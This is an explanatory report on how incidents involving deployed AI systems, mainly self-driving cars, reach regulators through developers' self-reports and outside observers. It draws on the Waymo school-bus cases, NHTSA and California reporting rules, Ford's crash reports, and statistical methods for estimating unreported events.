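# Third-party observation and developer self-reporting as evidence about deployed AI

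## What separates a third-party report from a developer's self-report?

People learn about a deployed AI system's misbehaviour in two main ways. A self-report is a record of what the system did that the developer, meaning the firm that makes or operates the system, files or publishes, such as a crash report to a regulator, a log or a safety report. A third-party observation comes from someone who neither builds nor operates the system, such as a police officer, the owner of a camera, a user or a researcher. Self-driving cars are a good case for comparing the two, because companies must report some of what their cars do and anyone on the street can watch them.

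Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anything. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes these events in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

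The bus carried several external cameras, some meant to catch drivers who ignore the stop arms. Their video could show that the Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the bus and that the stop arms were out, but not why the Waymo car moved. While the car waited, its software had sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". Nobody on East Oltorf Street could have seen that exchange. Someone with only the video might conclude that the software had ignored the bus, while someone with only the text of the exchange might conclude that the bus had its signals off and the car did nothing wrong.

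Two days after the preliminary account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB had determined no cause, and the article itself describes the investigation as ongoing. The case was still open on 20 April 2026, when the NTSB updated its public list, *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The remote assistant's wrong answer is on record, but the investigation has yet to determine whether it was the cause or whether the fault lies with a design that let one remote answer settle the matter.

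### Four questions to ask of any report

"Company" and "outsider" are coarse labels. Several people handle a report before anyone can use it, and they need not be on the same side. It is more useful to ask:

- Who observed the event?
- Who decided that it counted?
- Who filed the report?
- Who carried it to the regulator?

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers the recall that Waymo made in December 2025, a month before the Austin event, because its cars had been driving past school buses. NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US road-safety regulator. It publishes these forms, but the manufacturer writes them, so by authorship this is a self-report. Part of its evidence, however, is a count of 12 traffic tickets, and outside authorities decided that those 12 events were violations. Waymo then decided which tickets were related to the defect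 and filed the form. The form also describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September 2025 and went on too early. Waymo's own monitoring found that event and no ticket followed, so all four answers for it are "Waymo".

Compare the way NHTSA first took up the problem. In October 2025 its staff came across a media report of a Waymo car in Atlanta that had driven around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. They opened an investigation, and the opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), has "Media Reports" as the prompt and a zero in the column for manufacturer reports. Nobody had filed anything; the regulator went and fetched it. (The Atlanta event also took place on 22 September. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has stated in these documents that the two are the same event, and anyone who added the company's list to the press's list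 would risk counting it twice.)

Three months later NHTSA opened another investigation, this time because a Waymo car had struck a child near a school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists the prompt as "SGO Report", which means Waymo had told the regulator itself. The difference between the two cases comes mainly from the reporting rules rather than candour. The Standing General Order (SGO) requires named companies to report certain crashes that involve driving automation. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Striking a child meets that definition, but passing a school bus without touching anything doesn't. NHTSA had answered the second question, what counts, years before either event, and its answer left journalists,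 police and school districts to report the school bus incidents.

The four answers also depend on the kind of automation. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means that within set conditions they do all the driving and no human has to stand ready to take over. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must supervise it throughout. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and after a crash the owner may be the only person who knows that the system was on. If the owner complains to the manufacturer, the manufacturer has what the order calls notice, meaning that it has learned of the event. It must then report a crash that meets the criteria even if it has not verified the owner's account, so a filing under a car company's name may rest entirely on what a customer said. Notice can also come from a news story, a lawsuit or telematics, the data that a car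 sends automatically to its maker.

Third parties can report problems directly to a regulator without going through the developer. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, accepts complaints from anyone who witnesses a problem. Its website carries a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 times Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses, according to the trade publication The Robot Report.

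### From the event to the record

The public-health researchers Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, examined why official US statistics missed so many injuries at work. They adapted an Australian model in which a case must pass through a series of filters before it is recorded, and each filter holds some cases back. The same model fits AI systems. After an event happens, someone must notice it, recognise that the system caused it, report it, classify it and publish it.

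If each of those five filters lets through 80 per cent of the events that reach it, only about a third of all events end up in the published record (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That third is also a biased sample. Azaroff and her co-authors quote the model's originators as saying that the injuries that remain at each level "will be fewer and more severe". A bus pass without a crash is the sort of event that drops out.

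Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage in detecting events. A bystander notices only what happens nearby, and a bus camera records only what happens around its bus. A Level 4 developer has sensors on every car on every trip, which is how Waymo could find a pass that had not led to a ticket. But a person or a program still has to find the event in the recordings. On 12 January, the remote assistant had answered that the bus's signals were not active, so a search of the logs for passes with active signals could easily have missed that car.

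A witness can easily recognize automated driving when the driver's seat is empty. With Level 2 automation, though, a witness cannot tell from the pavement whether the human or the software was steering, and the maker may not know either. NHTSA's page on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some crashes may be missing because the owner never mentioned the automation and the car sent little or no data. Doctors have the same trouble recognizing illnesses caused by work. In one study that Azaroff and colleagues cite, 14 patients had asthma caused by their jobs, but doctors had asked only two of them about their work and had noted work-related symptoms in none.

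The developer's position is worse at the reporting step. It usually knows more than any witness and may have a legal duty to report, but it also has the most to lose. Witnesses have less to lose, but often have no particular reason to report. People who know about a problem don't always report it. In another study from the same review, more than 85 per cent of 98 employees at several industrial sites had work-related injuries or illness, but fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a problem. Some feared being disciplined or labelled complainers.

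Classification can exclude an event that everyone involved knows about. The order's definition of a crash, for example, leaves out incidents in which a vehicle passes a bus. Publication can then remove the useful part of a report, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items of a crash report confidential, including the narrative of what happened. When outsiders' reports are published, the risk is instead that a preliminary fact will be presented as a verdict, as in the trade magazine's headline.

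Developers of Level 4 systems tend to lose events when they choose what to report and under which heading. Outsiders tend to miss events because they were not there. Makers of Level 2 cars with poor telematics can fail to detect events, and can also lose detected events when they choose what to report and under which heading.

An audit is a third case, in which an outside body examines the developer's own records or systems. In 1997, for example, the US workplace regulator, OSHA, cited a plastics plant whose human resources manager had restricted the injury log to cases that needed hospital treatment, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments. Someone reading only the log would have thought the factory fairly safe. The NTSB's investigation in Austin also partly resembles an audit, since both Waymo and the school district are parties to it and details of the exchange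 with Michigan can only have come from Waymo's side. An auditor can restore events that the company saw and left out, but can't recover events that never entered the company's records unless somebody outside recorded them.

### What a count can mean

Three more terms are necessary before anyone can do arithmetic with reports. A reporting stream is a continuing flow of reports of one kind, with its own rules. Its coverage is the set of events and places that it could in principle record: for the Standing General Order, certain crashes on public roads in the United States in which the automation was on at some point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Its reporting rate is the share of events within that coverage that people do report. Researchers often state the complement, as in *Global reporting and underreporting of occupational diseases*, a systematic review that defines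 the underreporting rate as unreported cases divided by all cases. Exposure is the amount of use that gave the events a chance to happen, such as miles driven. Put together:

number of reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × reporting rate

If reports double from one year to the next, it could mean that the fleet drove twice as far, that the cars became twice as bad, or that people became twice as ready to complain, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. The order does not require companies to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the agency publishes its counts without adjusting them for exposure.

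How much this matters depends on what evidence about a deployed system needs to show: that a behaviour exists, how often it occurs, what caused it, whether it is getting worse, or whether a fix worked.

One good record is enough to establish that a system can do something, and it hardly matters who made the record. The Atlanta report showed that a Waymo car could drive around a stopped school bus. How often this happens is much harder to establish. When NHTSA opened that investigation, it had a single event, but it also knew that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week, and it inferred that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. That was a sensible reason to investigate, but it didn't provide a rate. School Bus Fleet's report that human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations doesn't help much either, because human drivers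 also do the vast majority of the driving.

A developer's clearest advantage over a third party is in identifying causes. In the recall report, Waymo traced the early passes to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the road. Street cameras could not have revealed this. Still, the explanation is the company's own, and it covered one batch of events. The pass on 12 January happened about two months after Waymo had finished installing the remedy and, on the NTSB's preliminary account, resulted instead from a person's mistaken answer.

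To tell whether a behaviour is getting worse, someone has to monitor it in the same way for the whole period. A company with the same sensors on all its cars can do this fairly well. Waymo's engineers found the defect while investigating what the recall report calls "increased rates of events". The report does not include the rates. Outsiders' counts are public more often, but they also rise when a district fits cameras to more buses or when the press takes an interest.

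Whether Waymo's fix worked is now disputed. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the software remedy. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's position that it has received no school-bus citation since March, which means the developer is using outsiders' records to defend its own repair. Both statements can be true if Waymo vehicles kept passing stopped school buses through the winter and then stopped doing so. But the absence of tickets is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first pass in Waymo's own chronology drew no ticket, and schools were on holiday for part of the time since March, leaving few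 buses to pass. A better test would compare how often Waymo vehicles passed the stopped school buses they encountered before and after the update, using Waymo's counts checked against bus cameras on the same streets.

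## How can anyone tell what a set of reports misses?

To estimate how many events went unreported, an analyst needs information from outside the list of reports, such as a known reporting rate or a second list of the same kind of event.

### Equal counts from unequal fleets

In symbols, the equation for report counts is:

expected reports = E × λ × p

Here E is exposure, λ (lambda) is the number of events per unit of exposure, and p is the reporting rate. The count is "expected" because chance will put an actual count somewhat above or below the average.

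Suppose, with invented numbers, that two fleets each drive 10 million miles. Fleet A has 2 events per million miles, and people report half of them. Fleet B has 20 events per million miles, and people report one in twenty. Each fleet produces 10 reports, although A had 20 events and B had 200. Ten years of reports would give a very precise estimate of the event rate λ multiplied by the reporting probability p, but would leave λ and p individually as uncertain as before. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* that p = 1, meaning that people reported every event, always fits such data. Anyone who divides reports by miles and calls the result an event rate has assumed that p = 1, usually without saying so.

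Separating λ from p requires outside information, and the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that information. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) corrected tuberculosis counts in Brazil using an existing World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of the overall reporting rate. Its simulations indicated that if the assumed rate is far from the true one, the corrected counts will probably be wrong. A less subjective source is a validation study, in which researchers check some cases thoroughly and count what the routine reports missed.

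A reporting rate for one kind of event also may not hold for another. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites an estimate that drivers did not report over half of all US crashes in 2019 to the police, compared with about a third of crashes with injuries. Reporting rates well below 100 per cent are common in other fields too, including for bird strikes on aircraft and side effects of drugs.

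An analyst can sometimes learn something about p from the reports themselves by making an assumption. In *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, Morando (2025) assumed that real crashes become exponentially rarer as the change in speed at impact rises, and that more severe crashes are more likely to be reported. From the shortage of mild crashes in the records, Morando estimated that about 77 per cent of rear-end crashes that damaged only property went unreported. This estimate depends most on the assumed curve for mild crashes, where there are the fewest data to check it against.

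Duplicate reports can also help estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the first report from a resident to establish that an incident exists, and later reports of the same incident to estimate how fast reports arrive. If known incidents draw one further report every two weeks on average (an invented figure), an incident that lasts four weeks has a chance of e⁻², or about 14 per cent, of drawing no reports. This method suits problems that stay in place for a while, unlike a car passing a school bus, which is over in seconds and can't be reported again by someone who comes along the next day.

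### When silence is evidence

If each event independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a report, the probability of receiving no reports is about 36 per cent after 20 events (0.95²⁰) and about 0.6 per cent after 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰). An absence of reports is therefore strong evidence against 100 events but weak evidence against 20. At this reporting rate, the probability of no reports falls below 5 per cent only once there have been 59 events. If each event had a 50 per cent chance of producing a report, five events would be enough.

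The general tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. Let H be the hypothesis that the events happened, and write P(report | H) for the probability of at least one report if H is true. Then:

ratio for a report = P(report | H) ÷ P(report | not H)

ratio for silence = [1 − P(report | H)] ÷ [1 − P(report | not H)]

Multiplying the prior odds of H by the appropriate ratio gives the new odds. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the odds should change.

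False reports raise P(report | not H), the probability of a report when H is false. Suppose H is "there were 20 events", the alternative is "there were none", and the chance of a mistaken report is 10 per cent under both. The probability of at least one report is then 68 per cent under H and 10 per cent under the alternative, so a report multiplies the odds of H by 6.8 and silence multiplies them by 0.36. If the chance of a mistaken report rises to 50 per cent, a report multiplies the odds by only 1.6, but silence still multiplies them by 0.36. As long as mistaken reports are equally likely under both hypotheses, they weaken the evidence from a report but not the evidence from silence.

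Developers also file crash reports for events that were not crashes. Teoh and colleagues reduced companies' Level 4 filings under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and judged that 76 of them were not crashes. In some, the car had run over small road debris or a parking gate arm had come down on it.

When an analyst calculates how likely it is that several events would all go unreported, the weakest assumption is that each goes unreported independently of the others. If there is a one-in-three chance that the whole reporting channel has failed (the complaint form is broken, say, or no cameras cover the area), the probability of receiving no reports is at least one in three, however many events there were. The analyst therefore needs evidence that the channel was working, and a few reports of other events from the same place and period would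 be enough.

When nearly all events of a certain kind are reported, a lack of reports can show that none occurred. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the filings and assumed that none had gone unreported, because a death would have drawn heavy media attention. That assumption is reasonable for deaths, but the same argument would be weak for cars that pass school buses without touching anything, since those incidents are less likely to draw attention.

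Reports can also leave out facts about the events they describe. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read the narratives in companies' crash filings. In 512 of those crashes the coded fields named a police agency, but in at least 237 of them the narrative never mentioned the police. Someone who read only the narratives would have concluded far too often that no officer was involved.

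### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a developer lists 80 events, outsiders list 30, and 20 events are on both lists (invented numbers again). The outsiders' list serves as a test of the developer's. Of the 30 events that outsiders saw, the developer had 20, or two-thirds. If the developer also caught two-thirds of all the other events, then its 80 events are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 120. The formula is:

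N = (developer's list × outsiders' list) ÷ overlap = 80 × 30 ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists together hold 80 + 30 − 20 = 90 different events, so an estimated 30 were seen by neither side. By the same estimate, the developer reported 67 per cent of all events and outsiders reported 25 per cent.

This formula tends to overshoot when the overlap is small, and it breaks down when the overlap is zero. The statistician D. G. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

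N = (80 + 1)(30 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 119

The usual variance formula gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 94 to 143, which accounts for chance but not for error from a false assumption.

*Understanding traffic crash under-reporting* (Janstrup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2016) applied Chapman's version to road crashes in the Danish province of Funen from 2003 to 2007. The police had 12,637 records of people in crashes, the hospitals had 18,896, and 4,334 were in both sets. The yearly estimates add up to about 55,000, twice the 27,199 that appeared in at least one set.

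That total is too high as a count of injured people. The study's separate estimates for deaths, severe injuries and slight injuries add up to only about 22,800. Nearly all the difference comes from the police records. In 2003, 1,812 people appeared only in those records, but just 233 of them fall into the three injury groups. The others had apparently been in crashes with material damage only, which the study included in its yearly totals. Unhurt people rarely go to hospital, so including them lengthens the police list but adds almost nothing to its overlap with the hospital list, which raises the estimate. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that the police recorded 66 to 73 per cent of severely injured car occupants but only 14 or 15 per cent of severely injured cyclists.

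*Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* reports that police in Malawi recorded 0.075 road deaths per 1,000 person-years and hospitals recorded 0.051, while capture–recapture gave an estimate of about 0.2. The WHO had reached a similar figure with a quite different statistical model. This agreement is reassuring, but both estimates could still be wrong, because nobody has a complete count to compare them with.

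### How the assumptions fail

The method assumes a closed population, correct matching between the lists, equal chances of being listed, and independent lists.

For events, a closed population means that both lists cover the same kind of event in the same area over the same period. If the developer's list runs from January to August and the outsiders' list from May to December, events from the first and last four months can't be on both, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. Cutting both lists down to the months and streets they share fixes this. The lists also have to use the same definitions, as the unhurt people in Funen show.

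When some events are more likely to be listed than others, the estimate can be too high or too low. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes two equally populous regions, where one list mostly captures people in region A and the other mostly captures people in region B. In an invented example, each region has 100 events, and each list catches 80 per cent of the events in its own region and 20 per cent of those in the other. Each list then holds 100 events, 32 of them shared, and the formula gives about 312 events when there are actually 200. If the events are instead divided into 100 severe and 100 mild ones, and both lists catch 80 per cent of the severe and 20 per cent of the mild, each list still holds 100 events, but they share 68 and the estimate drops to about 147.

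The second pattern is more likely for AI systems, because dramatic events attract the attention of both developers and outsiders. In this example, the analyst can get the correct estimate of 100 events in each group by estimating severe and mild events separately, but this method corrects only for differences that somebody has recorded.

Independence is the hardest condition for developers' lists to meet, because developers learn of some events from news stories and customers' complaints. In the earlier example, the developer listed 80 events and outsiders listed 30, with 20 on both lists and ten on the outsiders' list alone. If the developer learns of five of those ten and adds them, its list grows to 85 and the overlap to 25, and the estimated total falls from 120 to 102. If it adds all ten, the formula gives 90 × 30 ÷ 30 = 90, which would mean that no events were missing from both lists.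 The estimate gets worse as the developer's list becomes more complete, because the 30 unseen events still exist.

Waymo's count of 12 traffic tickets is an extreme case. An analyst who compared it with the authorities' records should find all 12 there. The formula would then return exactly the number of tickets the authorities issued, no matter how many passes went unticketed.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured", comparing them to fish set aside from the first net and then counted in the second catch. Their main example uses three lists of problem drug users in England (treatment, arrest and probation), which together held 192,551 people. Four statistical models, each with a different assumption about how the lists depend on one another, fitted the observed overlaps perfectly. Their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000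 to 927,000, and no one could tell from the lists which was right. Jones and colleagues advise recording who referred each case and when, and removing likely referrals before the analysis. In the invented example, that means crediting the developer only with events it found itself, which restores the original 80 and 20.

Reporting a problem to one place can also make someone less likely to report it to another. A user who has complained to the company may see no point in telling the regulator too, which makes the overlap between the two sets of reports too small and the estimate too high.

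If the analyst can't remove the dependence, they should report a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) sets limits on how strong the dependence might be and calculates the totals consistent with those limits. For two lists, the number of unseen events is θ × (developer only × outsiders only) ÷ overlap, where θ (theta) is the odds ratio, which measures how much being on one list raises the odds of being on the other. If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the example gives 60 × 10 ÷ 20 = 30 unseen events, for a total of 120. If θ is 3, there are 90 unseen events and the total is 180. An analyst who believes θ is between 1 and 3 should report 120 to 180.

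A better solution is to make one list independent. If that list is a random sample, the estimate stays valid even when some events are much more likely than others to appear on the other list. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call that sample an "anchor stream". They used a random sample of 200 patients to help estimate how many breast cancers had returned among survivors in the Atlanta area. For a fleet, reviewers could watch a random 10 per cent of all trips. If they found four events that weren't on the developer's list of 80, the estimate would be 80 + 4 ÷ 0.10 = 120. Because it rests on only four events, its standard error is about 19. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after the first list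 has closed, so that neither can influence the other. It also assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes, and for cars they would need the developer's recordings.

No published study appears to have used capture–recapture on automated-vehicle crashes or AI incidents, and the existing lists are poorly suited to it. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both had to file reports for the same Cruise crashes, so the overlap between their reports reflects a legal duty and gives no information about crashes missing from both. Databases of AI incidents depend on media coverage, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes, so an incident that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from all of them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that a database's count is probably a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if it includes some incidents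 twice. That is plausible, but it assumes that missed incidents outnumber false and duplicate entries, and comparing two press-based lists can't test that assumption.

### Linking the records

This arithmetic depends on knowing which entries in two lists describe the same event, and identifying them is called record linkage. Linkage errors can change the estimate a lot because the overlap is usually the smallest number in the formula. If the analyst misses 5 of the 20 true matches in the example, the estimate rises from 120 to 160, while adding 5 false matches would lower it to 96.

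In Funen the researchers could use a civil registration number that appeared in both police and hospital records. Most people who link records don't have such a number. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* counted 1,095 people injured on a road in Pakistan across three sets of records, some of them without names. Matching the nameless police and ambulance records on whatever details of date, time, age and sex were available reduced the total by 73. Allowing such details to differ between records finds more true matches but also more false ones. A study of severe influenza in France, reviewed in *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, allowed admission dates to differ by up to a week and ages by up to a year.

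Several filings on automated vehicles can describe the same crash, so they need to be linked before anyone compares them with outside records. Jang started with 3,773 filings, removed superseded versions and those outside the study's scope, and was left with 3,031, which described 2,668 separate incidents. NHTSA's data include an identifier for filings about the same incident. Teoh and colleagues criticize it for working at the company level instead of the crash level, but Jang found that it already linked 149 groups of Cruise and General Motors filings and left only five pairs to merge by hand. The identifier therefore works fairly well for linking filings from different companies, but it doesn't connect a filing to a police report, a bus video or a bystander's complaint.

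An analyst can match two records of the same incident only if they share an incident number or if both give the vehicle, the exact time with its time zone, and the coordinates. Each record should also give the software version, because a list that spans two releases may mix two different event rates. It also needs the date and source of the developer's first notice, so that the analyst can find the precaptured events. A chatbot conversation has no physical location, so the analyst has to match records by time, conversation identifier and model version.

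A match on subject alone does not show that two records describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial disclosures by type of risk, so a match there means only that a company had disclosed that kind of risk. Redaction also makes matching harder. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash narratives had redactions, and some were completely blacked out. When lists are short, even one unresolved match can matter. A shared incident number would have shown whether Waymo and NHTSA were describing the same school-bus pass on 22 September 2025.

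## What do makers of self-driving cars report, and can crash rates be built on it?

In the United States, self-reporting by makers of self-driving cars consists mainly of the crash reports they file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. NHTSA wrote the order to get early warning of defects, but researchers also use the reports to estimate how often automated cars crash. This is harder than spotting defects, because a company can report only the crashes it knows about and doesn't have to disclose how far its cars drove.

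### How a crash becomes a filing

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has named in the order and served with it. There were 106 in May 2026, according to the agency's request to renew its reporting rules, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Car owners, independent dealers and government bodies have no duties under the order.

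A named company has to report a sufficiently serious crash if its automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. At 70 mph a car covers about 940 metres in that time, so some reported crashes will have happened while a human was driving.

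How serious a crash has to be depends on the level of automation. (The stricter rules cover Levels 3 to 5, which the table calls Level 4 for short.)

| What happened | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 calendar days | Report within 5 calendar days |
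| A vehicle needed towing, but none of the above | No report | Report within 5 calendar days |
| Only property damage, and the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Another vehicle hit the automated car and did $1,000 of damage or less | No report | No report |

The five-day deadline starts when the company learns of the crash, so a carmaker that hears of a fatal crash a month after it happens and files four days later has met it. If the company later learns something materially new, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month, but NHTSA does not require it to seek further details. Injuries listed as unknown in the first report may therefore stay listed that way.

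These are the rules of the third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the worst crashes, Level 2 makers had to report crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and Level 4 companies had to report almost any contact. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports from companies that share a car.

The damage threshold excludes many crashes in which someone bumped into a stationary robotaxi. These were common before the amendment. The automated car was stationary in 429 of the 736 Level 4 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. Most were minor, so a regulator looking for defects probably loses little information. But a car can contribute to a crash by stopping where nobody expects it to, and NHTSA will now receive fewer reports of such crashes. The number of filings should also fall after June 2025 even if the cars drive as before, so a graph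 of filings that spans that date needs a break there.

The order's future depends partly on approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which federal agencies need by law to collect information from the public. The last approval, in March 2023, was for three years. In a notice dated 26 May 2026, NHTSA asked for three more years, with the rules unchanged, and opened a final 30 days of public comment. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

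### What an empty month means

Until June 2025, companies had to file a monthly report even when they had nothing to report. The third amendment dropped this requirement to save work. Now, when a company files no report for a month, it may have had no crashes, had only crashes that fell below the thresholds, never heard about the crashes, or heard about them and not filed.

How much this matters depends on how often the company normally files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any month there is a 5 per cent chance that a company's reporting system has broken down and produces nothing. If the company normally files three reports a month, a working system would produce an empty month only about 5 per cent of the time (e⁻³), so an empty month raises the chance of a breakdown from 5 to about 50 per cent. If it normally files one report every ten months, a working system would produce an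 empty month about 90 per cent of the time, so an empty month raises the chance only to 5.5 per cent and is almost no evidence of a breakdown. Many makers of Level 2 cars are closer to the second case. Nine of them filed fewer than ten reports each in four and a half years.

Somebody at the company had to check and sign each nil report, and a missing one was an obvious breach. But a nil report could not show that nothing had happened, because a company that had not heard of a crash would still file a nil report in good faith. The monthly report would be more useful if it also gave the number of claims and alerts the company had screened, so that NHTSA could see whether the system was working.

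### California asks for more

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still wants nil reports. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which it summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text for companies that are testing cars, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, requires them to file:

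- a full copy of every federal crash report about a crash in California;
- the miles that each car drove in autonomous mode, every month;
- every system failure that made a test driver take over, every month;
- every time a driverless car got stuck, with how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a railway line, every month;
- every hard braking event on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, meaning that the car braked at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph).

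A company with nothing to report under one of these headings must say so to the DMV. All the reports except those on crashes begin 120 days after the rules take effect.

If NHTSA rescinds its order, companies must still report crashes to California under the June 2025 criteria. Federal law forbids NHTSA to share confidential business information with states, so the California DMV asks companies directly for the full report. The public may still see only a redacted copy.

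The braking reports should include some near misses, which NHTSA declined to make companies report because of the extra work. They will include cases where a car detected a hazard late and stopped hard, but not cases where it never reacted, such as when it drove past a school bus at a steady speed.

California has also dropped its best-known statistic, the count of "disengagements". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required it. The DMV came to think that companies were reporting too many routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety, as it explained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The new category covers only takeovers in response to a failure that affects the driving. Companies must report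 these even when a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine without the driver, but they still decide what counts as a failure.

These duties come with a testing permit. The California Public Utilities Commission has its own requirements for robotaxi services, which the new rules do not change, according to Inside Global Tech. For cars in commercial service, California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* requires a recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must preserve that data for three years. No federal rule requires a Level 2 car to record whether its automation was on.

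### How Ford found out about its crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on an interstate in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. Both Mach-Es were running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes the investigation.

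Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked for details. In both cases it then informed NHTSA, as the order requires.

Both cars could send data to Ford, but Ford had not designed the data to reveal crashes, and they did not include whether the airbags had gone off. The San Antonio car stopped transmitting five and a half minutes before the impact, and its BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police photos showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the data were missing. The Philadelphia car called 911 automatically, and its BlueCruise module recorded the crash, starting two seconds before it, but the crash data that reached Ford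 contained nothing about BlueCruise.

The NTSB concluded that neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. The Philadelphia driver did tell the state police that her car had been in "auto drive", but she had also been drinking, and she put her speed at no more than 64 mph when the car had recorded 72.4.

The NTSB then looked at how Ford had learned of all 35 Level 2 crashes that it reported between July 2021 and December 2025:

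| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| The driver or the driver's representative | 16 |
| Unknown | 11 |
| An owner's complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Telematics | 2 |
| The NTSB | 1 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own test drive | 1 |

These records contain no clear case of a customer's car alerting Ford to a reportable crash. Of the two telematics entries, one concerned a pickup truck in which Ford was testing a system still under development. In the other, the written description shows that the driver had reported the crash.

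Ford also has to pick the relevant crashes out of a much larger set of incidents, and NHTSA sees only those Ford selects. At least 92 per cent of the incidents Ford screens come through its insurance service company, and Ford treats only 8 to 14 per cent of incoming incidents as possibly reportable.

Other companies' figures suggest that Ford is not unusual. Over the same four and a half years, nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 Level 2 crashes each, eight reported between 10 and 31, one reported 60 and another 99. Ford is among the eight because NHTSA's website counts only 31 of Ford's 35 reports. Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total.

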